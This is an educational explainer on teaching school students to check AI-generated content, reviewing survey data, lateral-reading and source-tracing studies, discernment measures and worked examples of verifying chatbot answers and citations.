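# Teaching students and teachers to verify AI-generated content in schools

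## What there is to check, and how success is measured

Verifying AI-generated content means finding out whether what an AI system says or shows is true. It is one part of AI literacy, the knowledge, skills and attitudes people need to understand, judge and use AI systems. Schools were teaching students to check websites and news stories years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Most of the strongest evidence on what works dates from that period, so applying it to AI requires some care.

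Almost all students now use AI. Germany's JIM study, a yearly survey of young people and media, questioned 1,200 German speakers aged 12 to 19 between late May and early July for its 2026 edition, published on 13 November. It found that 92% had used AI at least occasionally, according to EconoTimes' *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers Have Used AI Applications* (2026). Of those users, 75% had used it for homework or learning and 47% had used it in school. *Künstliche Intelligenz*, by Glöckler, Feierabend and colleagues (2026), gives the share using any AI application as 62% in 2024 and 91% in 2025, so the share has little room left to grow, but how young people use AI is still changing. In the 2026 survey, 47% regularly used AI to look for information, up eight percentage points, according to bildungsklick's *JIM-Studie 2026 veröffentlicht* (2026), and one in four read only the AI answer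 when using a search engine.

Surveys in other countries use different questions but find broadly similar results. Across 17 European countries, 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used generative AI within the past month, according to EU Kids Online survey data cited in Lampert and Thiel's *He Just Does Everything Right. He's Simply Smart* (2026). In the United States, Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that 70% of teenagers use AI for schoolwork. The broadest data come from PISA, the test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covered 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies in 2025 (OECD, 2026). On average across OECD countries, 14% of students never or almost never used a chatbot for schoolwork and about one in five did so almost daily, according to the OECD's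 *Student school life and beyond*. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% used one at least weekly "to help me learn". Use varies widely between countries, with non-users making up almost 40% of students in Japan and 4% in Vietnam, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026).

About six in ten students in OECD countries said that a school lesson had asked them to assess the quality of AI-generated information, with national shares ranging from 31% to more than 80%. Eight in ten said the same about online information in general. Students from poorer homes were less likely to report the AI task. A much lower share of American teenagers, 27%, said that a teacher had ever talked with them about AI, but neither of Common Sense Media's descriptions of that survey item mentions checking. Its press release describes a talk about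 what AI is and how it works, while *Teens in the AI Era* describes a talk about how to use AI safely.

None of these numbers measures whether anyone can check AI-generated content. The OECD did compare students' science scores, and after accounting for family background, it found that those who had practised checking AI-generated information scored no higher on average than those who had not. Practice in checking online information in general was associated with higher scores. A survey like this cannot separate cause from effect, and a science test does not measure how well students check information.

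### How a chatbot comes to write something false

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. To answer a question, the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece, adds one of the likelier ones to the text, and repeats the process hundreds of times for an answer of a few paragraphs. It does not look up facts during this process. If a student asks for the year of Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize, the model will almost certainly produce 1911, because many texts give that year for the prize. If the student asks for a date in the life of a minor chemist whom only a handful of pages mention, the model still produces a year in an equally confident sentence, but the year is more likely to be wrong because the training text contained so little about the chemist. Errors read as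 smoothly as true statements because the same process produces both. These errors are usually called hallucinations, or more plainly fabrications, meaning content with no basis in fact, such as an invented event, quotation or reference.

The way developers score their models adds to the problem. *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* (Wineburg and Ziv, 2025) reports a finding by researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that "I don't know" earns the same score as a wrong answer in training. Multiple-choice tests with no penalty for wrong answers reward guessing in the same way. With five options, a blind guess earns a fifth of a mark on average and a blank earns nothing, so students do best by answering every question.

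Even students who use these systems every week can misunderstand how they work. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 senior university students in computer engineering three open questions in autumn 2025. Most who explained the errors pointed to the way the systems generate text, but some described a model that searches an internal database and makes something up when the entry is missing. That belief is harmful in a lesson because it implies that an exact-looking date must have come from a source.

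Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. The software sends a query to a search engine and copies passages from the pages it finds into the model's input. The model then writes an answer, usually with links. *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, 2026) points out that, unlike a classic search engine, such a chatbot combines what it retrieved into one answer. Students get links to check, which a model answering without search does not reliably provide, but they no longer see a list of competing pages with their publishers' names. The model also still generates the sentence before each link word by word, so that sentence may claim more than the linked page does.

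### Who made it, and is it true?

Lessons on AI often confuse whether a machine made the content with whether the content is true. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, because chatbots and people can both get a fact right or wrong, such as the date of the Battle of Hastings.

The EconoTimes article on the German survey combines an AI-generated image with figures from a real survey of 1,200 people. The image shows teenagers with laptops in what the caption calls a Berlin classroom, and the caption also labels it as AI-generated. A student who rejected the page because of the image would discard good data. Confirming that a person wrote the article, however, would not help a student determine whether the 92% figure is right.

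It sometimes matters whether a person or an AI made something. A photograph is evidence of an event because a camera recorded it, so an AI-generated picture is not evidence, even if the event took place. A teacher marking an essay also has reasons to care who wrote it, however accurate it is. But students usually know when they are reading a chatbot's answer, and they need to decide whether to believe it.

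The ways in which the content can fail are worth keeping apart, because a check that finds one may miss another.

- A false claim. One of the students in Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey asked for a scientist's biography, received a detailed answer with dates, education and achievements, and found on looking online that some of it was wrong or made up. Any student preparing a class talk could meet the same thing.
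- An invented reference. A student asks for sources for a history essay and gets an author, a title and a journal for an article that nobody ever wrote.
- A real reference that does not support the claim. Suppose a student is writing about AI in German schools, and the chatbot states that 47% of teenagers use AI in lessons. Its link leads to a passage in which 47% is the share who regularly use AI to look for information. The page exists and the number is on it, but the number is about something else.
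- A misleading omission. A chatbot tells a student that people who use AI to summarise their reading score about 20 points lower in science. That matches the PISA results, and the answer leaves out OECD's warning that the gap does not show that AI did the harm, since students who are already struggling may be likelier to ask a chatbot for help.
- A synthetic image. A student making a poster on the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 picks out a dramatic street scene that an image generator produced last year.

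It is hard to say how often each kind of error occurs in schoolwork. Shoufan and Esmaeil collected 87 comments about particular faults, and nearly a quarter concerned wrong or non-existent sources, more than any other fault. But people can report only the errors they catch, and a non-existent paper is easier to catch than a missing caveat, so such counts probably understate omissions and citations that do not support the claim.

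### Four ways of checking

Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar page or answer to check other sources for information about it or whoever is behind it. Professional fact-checkers do this. Wineburg and Ziv's research group observed that they opened new browser tabs almost immediately when they came to an unfamiliar website.

Source tracing means following a claim, quotation, citation or image back to its original and checking that the original says or shows the same thing. For the 47% above, it means clicking the link and reading the passage around the number.

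Subject-knowledge checking means judging an answer by what one already knows about the subject or by working the problem out oneself. For example, a student might substitute a chatbot's value for *x* back into the equation, or run code the chatbot wrote.

Surface inspection means judging content by how it looks or sounds, such as its tone, layout, detail or visual glitches. In a pilot study, Wineburg and Ziv's group asked students to evaluate a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. One student wrote in its favour that "It gave a detailed response".

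That pilot is weak evidence, because Wineburg and Ziv describe it in an opinion article, without numbers, and their organisation, the Digital Inquiry Group, writes lessons meant to correct the habit. Its findings still fit what is known about how models learn. Training on human prose makes a model good at sounding like a competent writer, so sounding competent is poor evidence that a given sentence is true. Shoufan and Esmaeil's students also relied a good deal on impressions. Of 96 usable comments on how they spotted errors, 46% described some form of verification and the rest described a direct judgement of the answer. Some students took great length or too much detail as a warning sign, whereas those in the American pilot took detail as a mark of quality, so detail is not much use to either group in judging an answer. Slightly under half of the comments about impressions concerned answers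 that seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected, which students need some knowledge of the subject to notice.

The methods also catch different failures. Tracing quickly exposes an invented reference, because the student can't find the original, and it is the only direct way to catch a real reference that does not support the claim. It is weak against omissions, since every sentence may match its source while something important is in a source the chatbot did not cite. To catch an omission, the student needs either a second account or enough knowledge to notice what is missing. Lateral reading works somewhat differently for chatbots than for websites. A student can look up the reputation of a website's owner in a minute, but the company behind a chatbot never saw the answer, so its reputation is little help in judging a particular paragraph. The student has to look up the claim itself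 or the publishers of the pages the chatbot cites.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Counting the false answers students reject is a bad way to measure whether teaching one of these methods worked, because a student can get full marks by rejecting every answer.

The two mistakes to count are over-reliance, which is accepting a wrong AI answer, and under-reliance, which is rejecting a correct one. Discernment is the ability to tell true from false, measured by how much more often a person accepts true items than false ones. Response bias is a general tendency to accept or reject items regardless of whether they are true. A lesson can change response bias a lot without changing discernment.

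Suppose a student judges ten true answers and ten false ones. Before a lesson, the student accepts eight of the true answers and rejects five of the false ones, so 13 of the 20 judgements are right. After the lesson, the student accepts six of the true answers and rejects seven of the false ones. The total is still 13, although the student now accepts two fewer false answers and rejects two more true ones.

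Researchers often express discernment as a sensitivity score, written *d′* and pronounced "d prime", which comes from signal detection theory, the statistics of picking out a signal from noise. The formula is

*d′* = *z*(share of true answers accepted) − *z*(share of false answers accepted)

where *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve. A share of one half sits in the middle, at zero; larger shares give positive values and smaller ones negative. For the student in the example:

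Before: *z*(0.8) − *z*(0.5) = 0.842 − 0 = 0.84

After: *z*(0.6) − *z*(0.3) = 0.253 − (−0.524) = 0.78

A score of zero would mean that the student accepts false answers as readily as true ones. The bias has its own score, *c*, which is the average of the same two *z* values with the sign reversed. A negative *c* means the student leans towards accepting answers, and a positive *c* means the student leans towards rejecting them. The last column of the table shows results after a hypothetical better lesson, when the student rejects more of the false answers and still accepts the true ones.

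| | Before | After the lesson | After a better lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted, of 10 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| False answers accepted, of 10 (over-reliance) | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| True answers rejected, of 10 (under-reliance) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Right judgements, of 20 | 13 | 13 | 15 |
| Acceptance of true minus acceptance of false | 30 points | 30 points | 50 points |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.37 |
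| Bias (*c*) | −0.42 | 0.14 | −0.16 |

So the lesson made the student more suspicious but no better at telling true answers from false ones. The small drop in *d′*, from 0.84 to 0.78, is no cause for concern, because one student's 20 judgements are far too few to distinguish those values, and the gap between the two acceptance rates did not change. The student's bias did change, from a clear leaning towards belief to a slight leaning towards disbelief. If the test had contained only the ten false answers, the student's score would have risen from five to seven, and the school would have reported a success.

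Whether the new suspicion does any harm depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose the student accepts and rejects answers at the same rates as in the test, but 90 of every 100 answers are true. Before the lesson, the student judges 77 of them correctly (accepting 72 true answers and rejecting five false ones), and after it only 61 (54 and seven). If 90 of every 100 answers are false, the student judges 53 correctly before the lesson and 69 after. The two sets of habits do equally well only when true and false answers are equally common, as they are in the test. A lesson that teaches only suspicion therefore does more harm as AI systems make fewer errors.

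Wrongly doubting a chatbot and wrongly trusting it seldom do equal harm. When a student asks how to dilute an acid, for example, wrongly trusting the answer is worse. If doubt leads students to look the matter up, rejecting a true answer at first may delay them by only a few minutes, and the checking should also improve their discernment. A test can measure that improvement only if students may leave the page while they take it. If they must judge an answer on the spot, they can't use lateral reading or source tracing, so the test measures only what they already know and how the answer strikes them.

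## Lateral reading: the field trial in Lincoln, Nebraska, and what followed

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) asked 45 people to think aloud as they judged live websites on a laptop. Ten were professional fact-checkers, ten were historians with doctorates, and 25 were first-year students at Stanford University, which had rejected 95% of its applicants in 2016. At the start of every task, the researchers reminded participants that they could open new tabs or do whatever else they normally would.

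In one task, participants compared two online articles on bullying. One was from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional organisation of paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The other was from the American College of Pediatricians, which has a few hundred members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's site looks like any medical body's, with a logo, a motto and an article with an abstract and references. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians wavered between the two, and 60% of the students chose the College.

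The fact-checkers did better because they spent so little time on the article. One looked at the College's page for eight seconds, typed the organisation's name into Google and read on Wikipedia how it began. After 80 seconds he went back to the article, where he noticed a phrase about not singling out any group and took it as a reference to gay students. On average the fact-checkers left the page after 32 seconds. Nine of the 25 students never left it. They liked its bullet points, layout and lack of advertisements, while seven of the ten historians commented on the references at the bottom.

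Participants also looked at minimumwage.com, where an article argued that Danish-style wages would raise food prices and reduce jobs in the United States. The site describes itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, but both are the work of Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. All ten fact-checkers discovered this, in an average of three minutes and 25 seconds. Six historians also did, taking six minutes on average, as did 40% of the students, who took almost seven.

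This small study of professional fact-checkers is good evidence of how skilled people work, but Wineburg and McGrew did not try to teach anyone the method. Journalists had also already exposed the sites that the fact-checkers examined. If nobody had written about Berman and Company, opening a new tab would have helped much less.

American high school students seldom worked this way. *Students' Civic Online Reasoning* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested 3,446 of them between June 2018 and May 2019, using six written tasks and a live internet connection. The sample matched the demographic profile of the country's high school students. One task asked whether a video posted on social media was strong evidence of voter fraud in the 2016 Democratic primary. Students could find articles debunking such videos with a short search, for example on the fact-checking site Snopes. According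 to Breakstone's 2025 slides, *Digital Literacy in an Age of AI*, three students identified the post's Russian source, fewer than one in a thousand. Students could have had other good reasons to reject the post, so this figure doesn't measure how many judged it correctly.

### Six lessons in government class

The Stanford History Education Group, which has since left the university and become the Digital Inquiry Group, turned the fact-checkers' habits into a curriculum called Civic Online Reasoning. Six teachers in a California district first tried it with 441 students. The group's *Civic Online Reasoning* describes the rise in scores as modest but promising. After studying the students' answers and talking with the teachers, the researchers decided to teach fewer strategies more thoroughly and rewrote the lessons to spend more time on lateral reading.

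The full trial took place in Lincoln, Nebraska, in spring 2019, in a government course that the district requires. The researchers trained six of the district's social studies teachers, who then taught six lessons over three months. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) compared the 271 students in these classes with 228 who took the course as usual. Each lesson lasted 50 minutes, according to *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022), so the six lessons took five hours in all.

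The third lesson illustrates the method. The teacher opens the website of the Against Malaria Foundation and shows the class how to judge it without leaving the site, which the researchers call vertical reading. The site looks unpromising, with a .com address, a plain design, a few simple bullet points and red donation tabs. Students then search in groups for what others have written about the foundation. They learn that it is a respected British charity that provides mosquito nets, and that GiveWell, an organisation that rates charities, considers it highly cost-effective.

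The next item is a tweet about health from Joseph Mercola, who describes himself as a physician and has more than 280,000 followers. The tweet gives a specific fact and links to an article, so it looks better than the charity's site. A search shows that he sells controversial supplements and that the US Food and Drug Administration had warned him three times about illegal claims for his products.

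The two examples are a clever pair because Mercola looks more reliable than it is, and the charity less. A class that had only become more suspicious would get Mercola right and the charity wrong. Dave Nebel, who taught the malaria lesson to seniors at one of the Lincoln schools, told them that lateral reading "almost trains you to avoid the actual source you're on", according to Lincoln Public Schools' *Stanford study is latest LPS effort to teach digital citizenship*.

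Students did seven tasks before the lessons and seven matching tasks with different material afterwards. The last column of the table gives the correct verdict for each pair.

| Before the lessons | After the lessons | Sound verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Article on technology for small businesses by the chief executive of eBay | Article on millennials' spending "presented by the Bank of America" | Doubt it |
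| Photo from an unknown Twitter user, said to show the Syrian war | Photo from an unknown Imgur user, said to show flowers affected by the Fukushima disaster | Too little to go on |
| Climate website of a group that fossil fuel companies sponsor | Another website of that kind | Doubt it |
| Student debt: official chart or unattributed infographic | Minimum wage: official chart or unattributed infographic | Prefer the official chart |
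| Animal testing: Wikipedia entry or a student essay on a college site | Gun control: Wikipedia entry or a National Rifle Association text on a Duke University page | Prefer Wikipedia |
| Anonymous comment on the death penalty | Anonymous comment on school start times | Doubt it |
| Locked Wikipedia page on the Statue of Liberty | Locked Wikipedia page on George Washington | Trust it |

The scorers agreed closely on the written answers, with a weighted kappa between 0.91 and 0.99 on every task (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

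Students who had the lessons averaged 5.1 points afterwards, by Breakstone's figures. That was roughly double their average beforehand, Andrews reports, but only half of the points available. Both groups averaged between 2.0 and 2.9 before the lessons, as did the regular classes at the end.

Five hours of teaching made a clear difference but left a lot of room for improvement. Part of the gain could have come from greater suspicion, because the right response in four of the seven tasks was to withhold trust, though students had to give good reasons to score well. Wineburg and colleagues list lateral reading among the skills needed for only one task, the climate website. The others mostly depend on recognising a conflict of interest or an anonymous source, or on knowing how Wikipedia works. The test therefore measured the effect of the whole curriculum and can't show how much lateral reading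 contributed.

The researchers wrote the lessons and the test, and Google's charitable arm paid for the study. Andrews calls it a randomised experiment, while Wineburg and colleagues describe a matched design, with an analysis that accounts for students being grouped in classes. That grouping matters because one gifted teacher can raise the scores of a whole class. Only six teachers gave the lessons, so the 499 students provide much less evidence than they would if each had been taught separately. The second test came at the end of the course, so it can't show whether the students were still reading laterally a year later.

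The group has since moved beyond government classes. *Civic Online Reasoning Across the Curriculum* (McGrew and Breakstone, 2022) reports that 574 students improved between a first and second test when teachers spread the lessons over several subjects. *Learning to evaluate sources of science (mis)information on the internet* (Pimentel, 2025) is an exploratory study that adapted the approach for high school science. Gains from one test to the next are weaker evidence than the Lincoln comparison, since students may do better the second time simply because they know what to expect.

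### What another school could expect

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) is a meta-analysis that combined the results of 64 controlled studies, with 17,120 participants in total, on teaching people to judge the credibility of a source. On average, taught groups scored 0.42 standard deviations higher than untaught groups (*g* = 0.42). An effect of that size puts the average taught student ahead of about 66% of untaught students.

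Fendt and colleagues sorted the studies into four approaches. Sourcing means asking who wrote a document, when and why. Historical thinking also involves examining the circumstances in which the author wrote and comparing the document with others. Multiple document literacy is the ability to combine information from several texts that may disagree.

| Approach | Studies | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
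|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral reading | 14 | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.75 | −0.34 to 1.44 |
| Historical thinking | 7 | 0.42 | 0.31 to 0.52 | 0.01 to 0.82 |
| Sourcing | 23 | 0.41 | 0.30 to 0.51 | −0.30 to 1.11 |
| Multiple document literacy | 20 | 0.35 | 0.24 to 0.45 | −0.47 to 1.16 |
| All | 64 | 0.42 | 0.35 to 0.49 | −0.33 to 1.17 |

Lateral reading performed best of the four approaches, but its lead is uncertain. Fendt and colleagues accepted a 10% risk of a false positive in their tests, while most researchers accept 5%. The difference between lateral reading and the other three approaches combined had a *p* value of 0.093, which is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. Lateral reading's advantage over multiple document literacy is about as uncertain (*p* = 0.067), and the data do not distinguish lateral reading from sourcing or historical thinking individually.

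The two intervals in the table are easy to confuse. The confidence interval is for the average effect across all 64 studies, and its range of 0.35 to 0.49 means that the researchers know this average quite well. The prediction interval is more relevant to a single school, because it is the range in which the effect in one new study of this kind would probably fall. It runs from −0.33, where taught students do somewhat worse than untaught ones, to 1.17, where they do far better.

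If the effects follow a bell curve, an interval that reaches 0.75 either side of the average implies a standard deviation of about 0.38. Zero is then 1.1 standard deviations below the average of 0.42, so about one effect in seven would be zero or negative. More than one in four would be below 0.2, the usual mark of a small effect. A head teacher who adopts such a programme should still expect it to help, but not necessarily by as much as the average.

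To test the programme on its own students, the school would need an untaught comparison group and a lot of students. With 25 students in each group, chance alone could push the measured difference about 0.55 above or below the true one, so a useless programme and a good one could easily look alike. With 250 in each group, about the size of the Lincoln trial, the margin shrinks to about 0.18. Both figures assume that the school assigns students one by one; assigning whole classes makes the margin wider. A trial this large is a job for a district or several schools together.

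The meta-analysis leaves most of the difference between successful and unsuccessful programmes unexplained. Effects were larger where students searched the open internet (0.55) than where they used no digital technology (0.38). In lateral reading, each additional 100 minutes of teaching went with an increase of about 0.10 in the effect. But when Fendt and colleagues put all the characteristics that mattered into one model, the share of variation that chance could not account for fell only from 87% to 85%.

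The average effect was larger on how students searched (0.51) and what they knew about sources (0.52) than on how well they judged credibility (0.29). Correcting for the possibility that small studies exaggerate effects reduced the overall effect to 0.36, although the researchers' other tests showed no sign that unfavourable results were missing.

A large trial outside school had less encouraging results. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026), published in *Psychological Science*, reports a randomized trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults. Some learned lateral reading to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones, while others learned to search online for evidence about a particular claim. Both groups became slightly better at discernment, but not every gain was distinguishable from zero. Two weeks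 later, their results were no longer distinguishable from those of people who had not received the training.

All the groups had improved after two weeks, including the one without training, so it isn't quite right to conclude that people forgot what they had learned. Perhaps taking the first test gave them practice or made them more careful. The trial gives no good reason to think that the training had a lasting benefit of its own.

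Both trained groups appeared to search more. Lateral reading also lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while online search raised trust in trustworthy ones. A school worried about students who believe nothing might therefore want to teach both.

These results don't contradict the Lincoln trial, because they come from adults in an online sample, whereas the Lincoln students took a required course with a teacher, classmates and three months to practise. The German result is a warning mainly for schools that hope to cover the subject in one assembly or a short video.

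### Where students go wrong

Teaching students to leave a page is the easy part. In Wineburg and McGrew's study, some students clicked away quickly and still learned nothing useful. One glanced at the minimum wage article, then spent two minutes playing with an interactive map on the same site. After five minutes, 80% of the students had spent no time investigating who was behind the site.

Other readers know what they want to find out but can't find it. One historian searched for the name of minimumwage.com, typing it as two words and adding nothing else, and got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She added the word "conservative" with a question mark, got another useless page, and went back to reading the site. Adding a word such as "funding" would probably have been enough. A school that teaches lateral reading without teaching how to search may leave its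 students with the same problem.

Class discussion can also miss the point. *Conversations After Lateral Reading* analysed what six high school classes talked about during four lessons, to see whether they discussed only the particular examples or also knowledge and skills that students could use again. The difference is easy to overlook in a lively lesson. After the Mercola exercise, students may remember that Mercola sells supplements, but they need to remember how they found that out so that they can check other doctors with large followings.

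Students also have to decide which sites to trust when they check a source. The worksheet for the malaria lesson has them name the websites they used for checking and explain how they know those sites are trustworthy. In principle, this checking could go on forever, because each site used to verify another would itself need verifying. Fact-checkers stop when several independent, well-known sources agree. A 15-year-old who has heard of few newspapers has less to go on and may stop at the first confidently worded result.

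Students must also check the source and the claim separately, because the two need different evidence. *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration* (2026), a study in the *American Educational Research Journal*, concerns how students reason about both during lateral reading lessons. Finding out that a lobbying firm runs a website is a reason to be careful with everything on it, but it does not make any particular number on it wrong. A reputable newspaper can also get a number wrong. A student who searches for the publisher, finds it respectable and stops has checked the source but not the claim. Stopping there seldom mattered much on the websites that researchers used for the early studies, because the hidden sponsor was the main thing to discover, but it matters a great deal with a chatbot.

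### When there is no "About" page

Wineburg and McGrew's study, the national test, the Lincoln trial and the follow-up across school subjects all came before ChatGPT. The German trial appeared in July 2026, but it dealt with news outlets and claims, not chatbot answers. The meta-analysis by Fendt and colleagues covers studies from 2002 to 2025. They had no category for chatbots when they recorded the technology each programme used, and they excluded studies that dealt only with checking claims. Their figure of 0.55 for lateral reading is therefore an estimate of how well people learn to judge sources, which chatbot answers often lack.

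Some educators expect the skill to carry over anyway. Laflen (2026) takes that view in the title of *Traditional Information Literacy Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts*. The view has some merit, since students seem to mistake quantity for quality with chatbots as they do with websites. In Wineburg and Ziv's pilot, one student praised an unsourced ChatGPT answer for its detail, and another wrote, "It touches on everything you could think of to ask." In the earlier study, a Stanford student had preferred the College's article on bullying because it "gave me more information". The pilot can't show how common the mistake is, but a student who makes it with websites is unlikely to stop with a chatbot, which can produce as much text as the student requests.

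Lateral reading is harder to apply to chatbots than to websites. Breakstone asks the same question of both: "Who is behind the information?" The answer for a website is an organisation with a history that others have written about. But the question has a useful answer for a chatbot's paragraph only when the chatbot names the pages it drew on.

Lessons for AI answers therefore focus more on the claim. In *How do I fact-check AI search results?*, Mah offers a 60-minute lesson in which students learn to define lateral reading, use it to research a topic and evaluate AI responses for accuracy. They also consider how to prompt an AI system for better information. In the Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims*, written with the civics organisation iCivics, students first learn how chatbots produce information, then use lateral reading to investigate a chatbot's claims.

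To illustrate that second stage, suppose a student asks a chatbot whether the United States should raise its minimum wage. The chatbot replies, among other things, that higher wages push up prices and that a Big Mac costs 17% more in Denmark than in the United States. It links to minimumwage.com.

The student first separates the claim about the price difference from the claim that wages caused it. The student then opens the link and finds prices of $5.60 in Denmark and $4.80 in the United States, a difference of 17%. The chatbot has quoted its source correctly, and a student who stopped here would accept the whole answer.

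The student then reads laterally in the original sense, leaving minimumwage.com to search for the organisation behind it together with a word like "funding", and finds the public relations firm. The chatbot's answer gave no hint of the firm and made the lobbyist's argument sound as neutral as everything else, whereas the original website at least showed a name and an "About" tab.

The price may still be correct, since a lobbyist can quote a true number. So the student has to check the claims themselves by looking for a comparison of prices and jobs in the two countries from someone who doesn't work for restaurants. A good search might turn up other reasons why food costs more in Denmark, such as taxes, or evidence that wages are part of the reason. Either would help the student more than knowing who owns the website.

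If the chatbot had given no link, the student could have done only this last search. The student could also ask the chatbot for sources, and Wineburg and Ziv's group is experimenting with teaching students to ask. The group wants them to steer the chatbot away from Reddit threads and random blog posts and towards sources with expertise. Students then have publishers to investigate again, provided the sources exist and contain what the chatbot attributes to them.

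Checking a chatbot's answer takes longer than checking a website. Lateral reading was quick because one search about a source could show how far to trust hundreds of pages. Fact-checkers needed an average of 51 seconds to connect minimumwage.com with the Employment Policies Institute, and what they then learned about the institute applied to every article on the site. A chatbot's answer may contain ten claims with ten different origins, and confirming one of them is little help in judging the other nine. No student will check all ten for ordinary homework, so students have to choose, and educators disagree about whether they should begin with whatever "sounds fishy".

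Search results have also changed. In 2019, a student in Lincoln who left a page and searched for an organisation got a list of other pages. Today the search engine may put an AI-written summary at the top, and one in four young people in the German JIM survey read nothing else. A student who checks a chatbot's claim by reading only the summary has left the page, as the lesson taught, but has only compared one AI answer with another, and both may draw on the same website. To get the independent view that the fact-checkers wanted, the student has to scroll past the summary and open the pages underneath.

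## Source tracing: following an AI answer back to its origins

The main school evidence on source tracing comes from CTRL-F, a Canadian programme that CIVIX, a civic education charity, launched in 2020. Students learn to investigate who is behind a source, check whether other reliable sources report the same claim, and trace information to its original context. These skills match the last three steps of SIFT (stop, investigate, find, trace), a routine for checking online claims developed by Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist. Caulfield helped to design the CTRL-F materials and trained the teachers, according to CIVIX (2021).

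Many schools still use checklists such as the CRAAP test, in which students score a page on its currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. A checklist keeps students on the page itself, and a competent lobbyist can write a page that meets most of the criteria. *Introducing information literacy and careers in librarianship* describes a course for New York City high school students that switched from CRAAP to SIFT in late 2024 because its designers thought SIFT had better evidence behind it.

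CIVIX tested its programme in the 2020/21 school year. Eighty teachers attended a two-hour workshop and then taught about seven hours of lessons to students in grades 7 to 12, as two CIVIX staff members describe in *The Case for a Lateral Reading Approach to Online Source Evaluation* (Canadian Teacher Magazine). Before the lessons, students judged four real sources and claims, some reliable and some not, and explained their answers. They took a similar test a week after the lessons ended. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) analyses the results of 2,278 students who took the programme. It compares 316 of them with 287 students who had not been taught it, matching the classes by teacher.

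Students left the page to look something up 11% of the time before the lessons and 59% afterwards. The share of answers that used meaningful context to support a correct verdict rose from 9% to 50%. These figures from CIVIX compare taught students with their own earlier results, but the taught students also used lateral reading more than the untaught classes did. Before the lessons, many students said they preferred some of the right strategies but rarely used them, and the lessons narrowed that gap.

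About six weeks after the lessons, students still used lateral reading just as much, according to CIVIX's *The Evidence*. By contrast, the German adults who took a short online training had no detectable advantage after two weeks. However, all 994 students who took the later test in Brodsky and colleagues' analysis had received the lessons, so some of the lasting gain may come from practice with the test.

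CTRL-F taught its three skills together, and the 59% figure includes any research away from the page, so the trial can't show how much tracing contributed. The trial also took place before ChatGPT, when students were judging websites and posts with a visible publisher.

### Four checks for an AI answer

Tracing is the last step in SIFT because someone reading a website can usually investigate its publisher first. With an AI answer, students have to trace first to find a publisher at all. They can work through four questions in order:

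1. Does the cited source exist?
2. Does it support the claim in the answer?
3. Is it the original, or a copy or summary of something else?
4. Is it a good source for this particular claim?

The order saves work, since the reputation of a page doesn't matter if the claim isn't on it.

Suppose a student preparing a class talk on Artemis II, NASA's 2026 crewed flight to the Moon, searches Google and reads the AI Overview, the summary that often appears above the results. It describes Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, and gives links. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) recorded this claim from an actual AI Overview, along with the text of the pages it cited, in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*.

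The student opens the link and finds a real page about the mission, so the source exists. If the answer had given only an author and a title, the student would have had to search for the exact title. Finding nothing would be a reason for suspicion, but it wouldn't prove that the source was made up. Even researchers get this wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be found, but a re-examination traced the result to errors in the automated checking. A student can make a similar mistake by mistyping a title or looking online for a book that only a library has.

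Next, the student presses Ctrl+F to search the page for "orbit". According to the page, the spacecraft "will not land on the moon or even go into lunar orbit". The plan is to loop around the Moon and come home, whereas a spacecraft in orbit keeps circling. The AI's answer fails the check, even though the link works and the page is about the right mission. A student who had only skimmed the page for "Artemis" and "Moon" would probably have accepted the answer.

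The student now has a better claim, that the spacecraft was to loop around the Moon, and can ask the remaining questions about it. If the page is a news article, its description of the route probably came from NASA, so the student looks for NASA's own account. Finding the original recovers details lost in copying and keeps the student from counting five articles based on one press release as five sources.

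NASA is a good source for the route of its own spacecraft, but a weaker one for whether the mission was worth the money, because it has an interest in the answer. The date also matters. A page from before the launch can show what NASA planned, but the student needs a later one to tell the class what the crew did.

In this example the cited page contradicts the answer. More often, the page doesn't mention the claim. Another overview in Xu and colleagues' data stated that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site, but none of the cited pages mentioned AXS. The claim could still be true, but the links don't support it, so a student would have to look for a page that does.

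### How well AI citations hold up

Invented references used to be the most obvious problem. When researchers asked earlier models such as GPT-4 and Llama for scientific literature, between 78% and 98% of the titles they listed were invented, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. Systems that search before they answer do much better. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three recent Chinese models on unsolved biomedical questions and found that almost all the papers they cited were real, although one model still invented many clinical trial identifiers. A student who checks only that the link opens will therefore accept nearly every citation.

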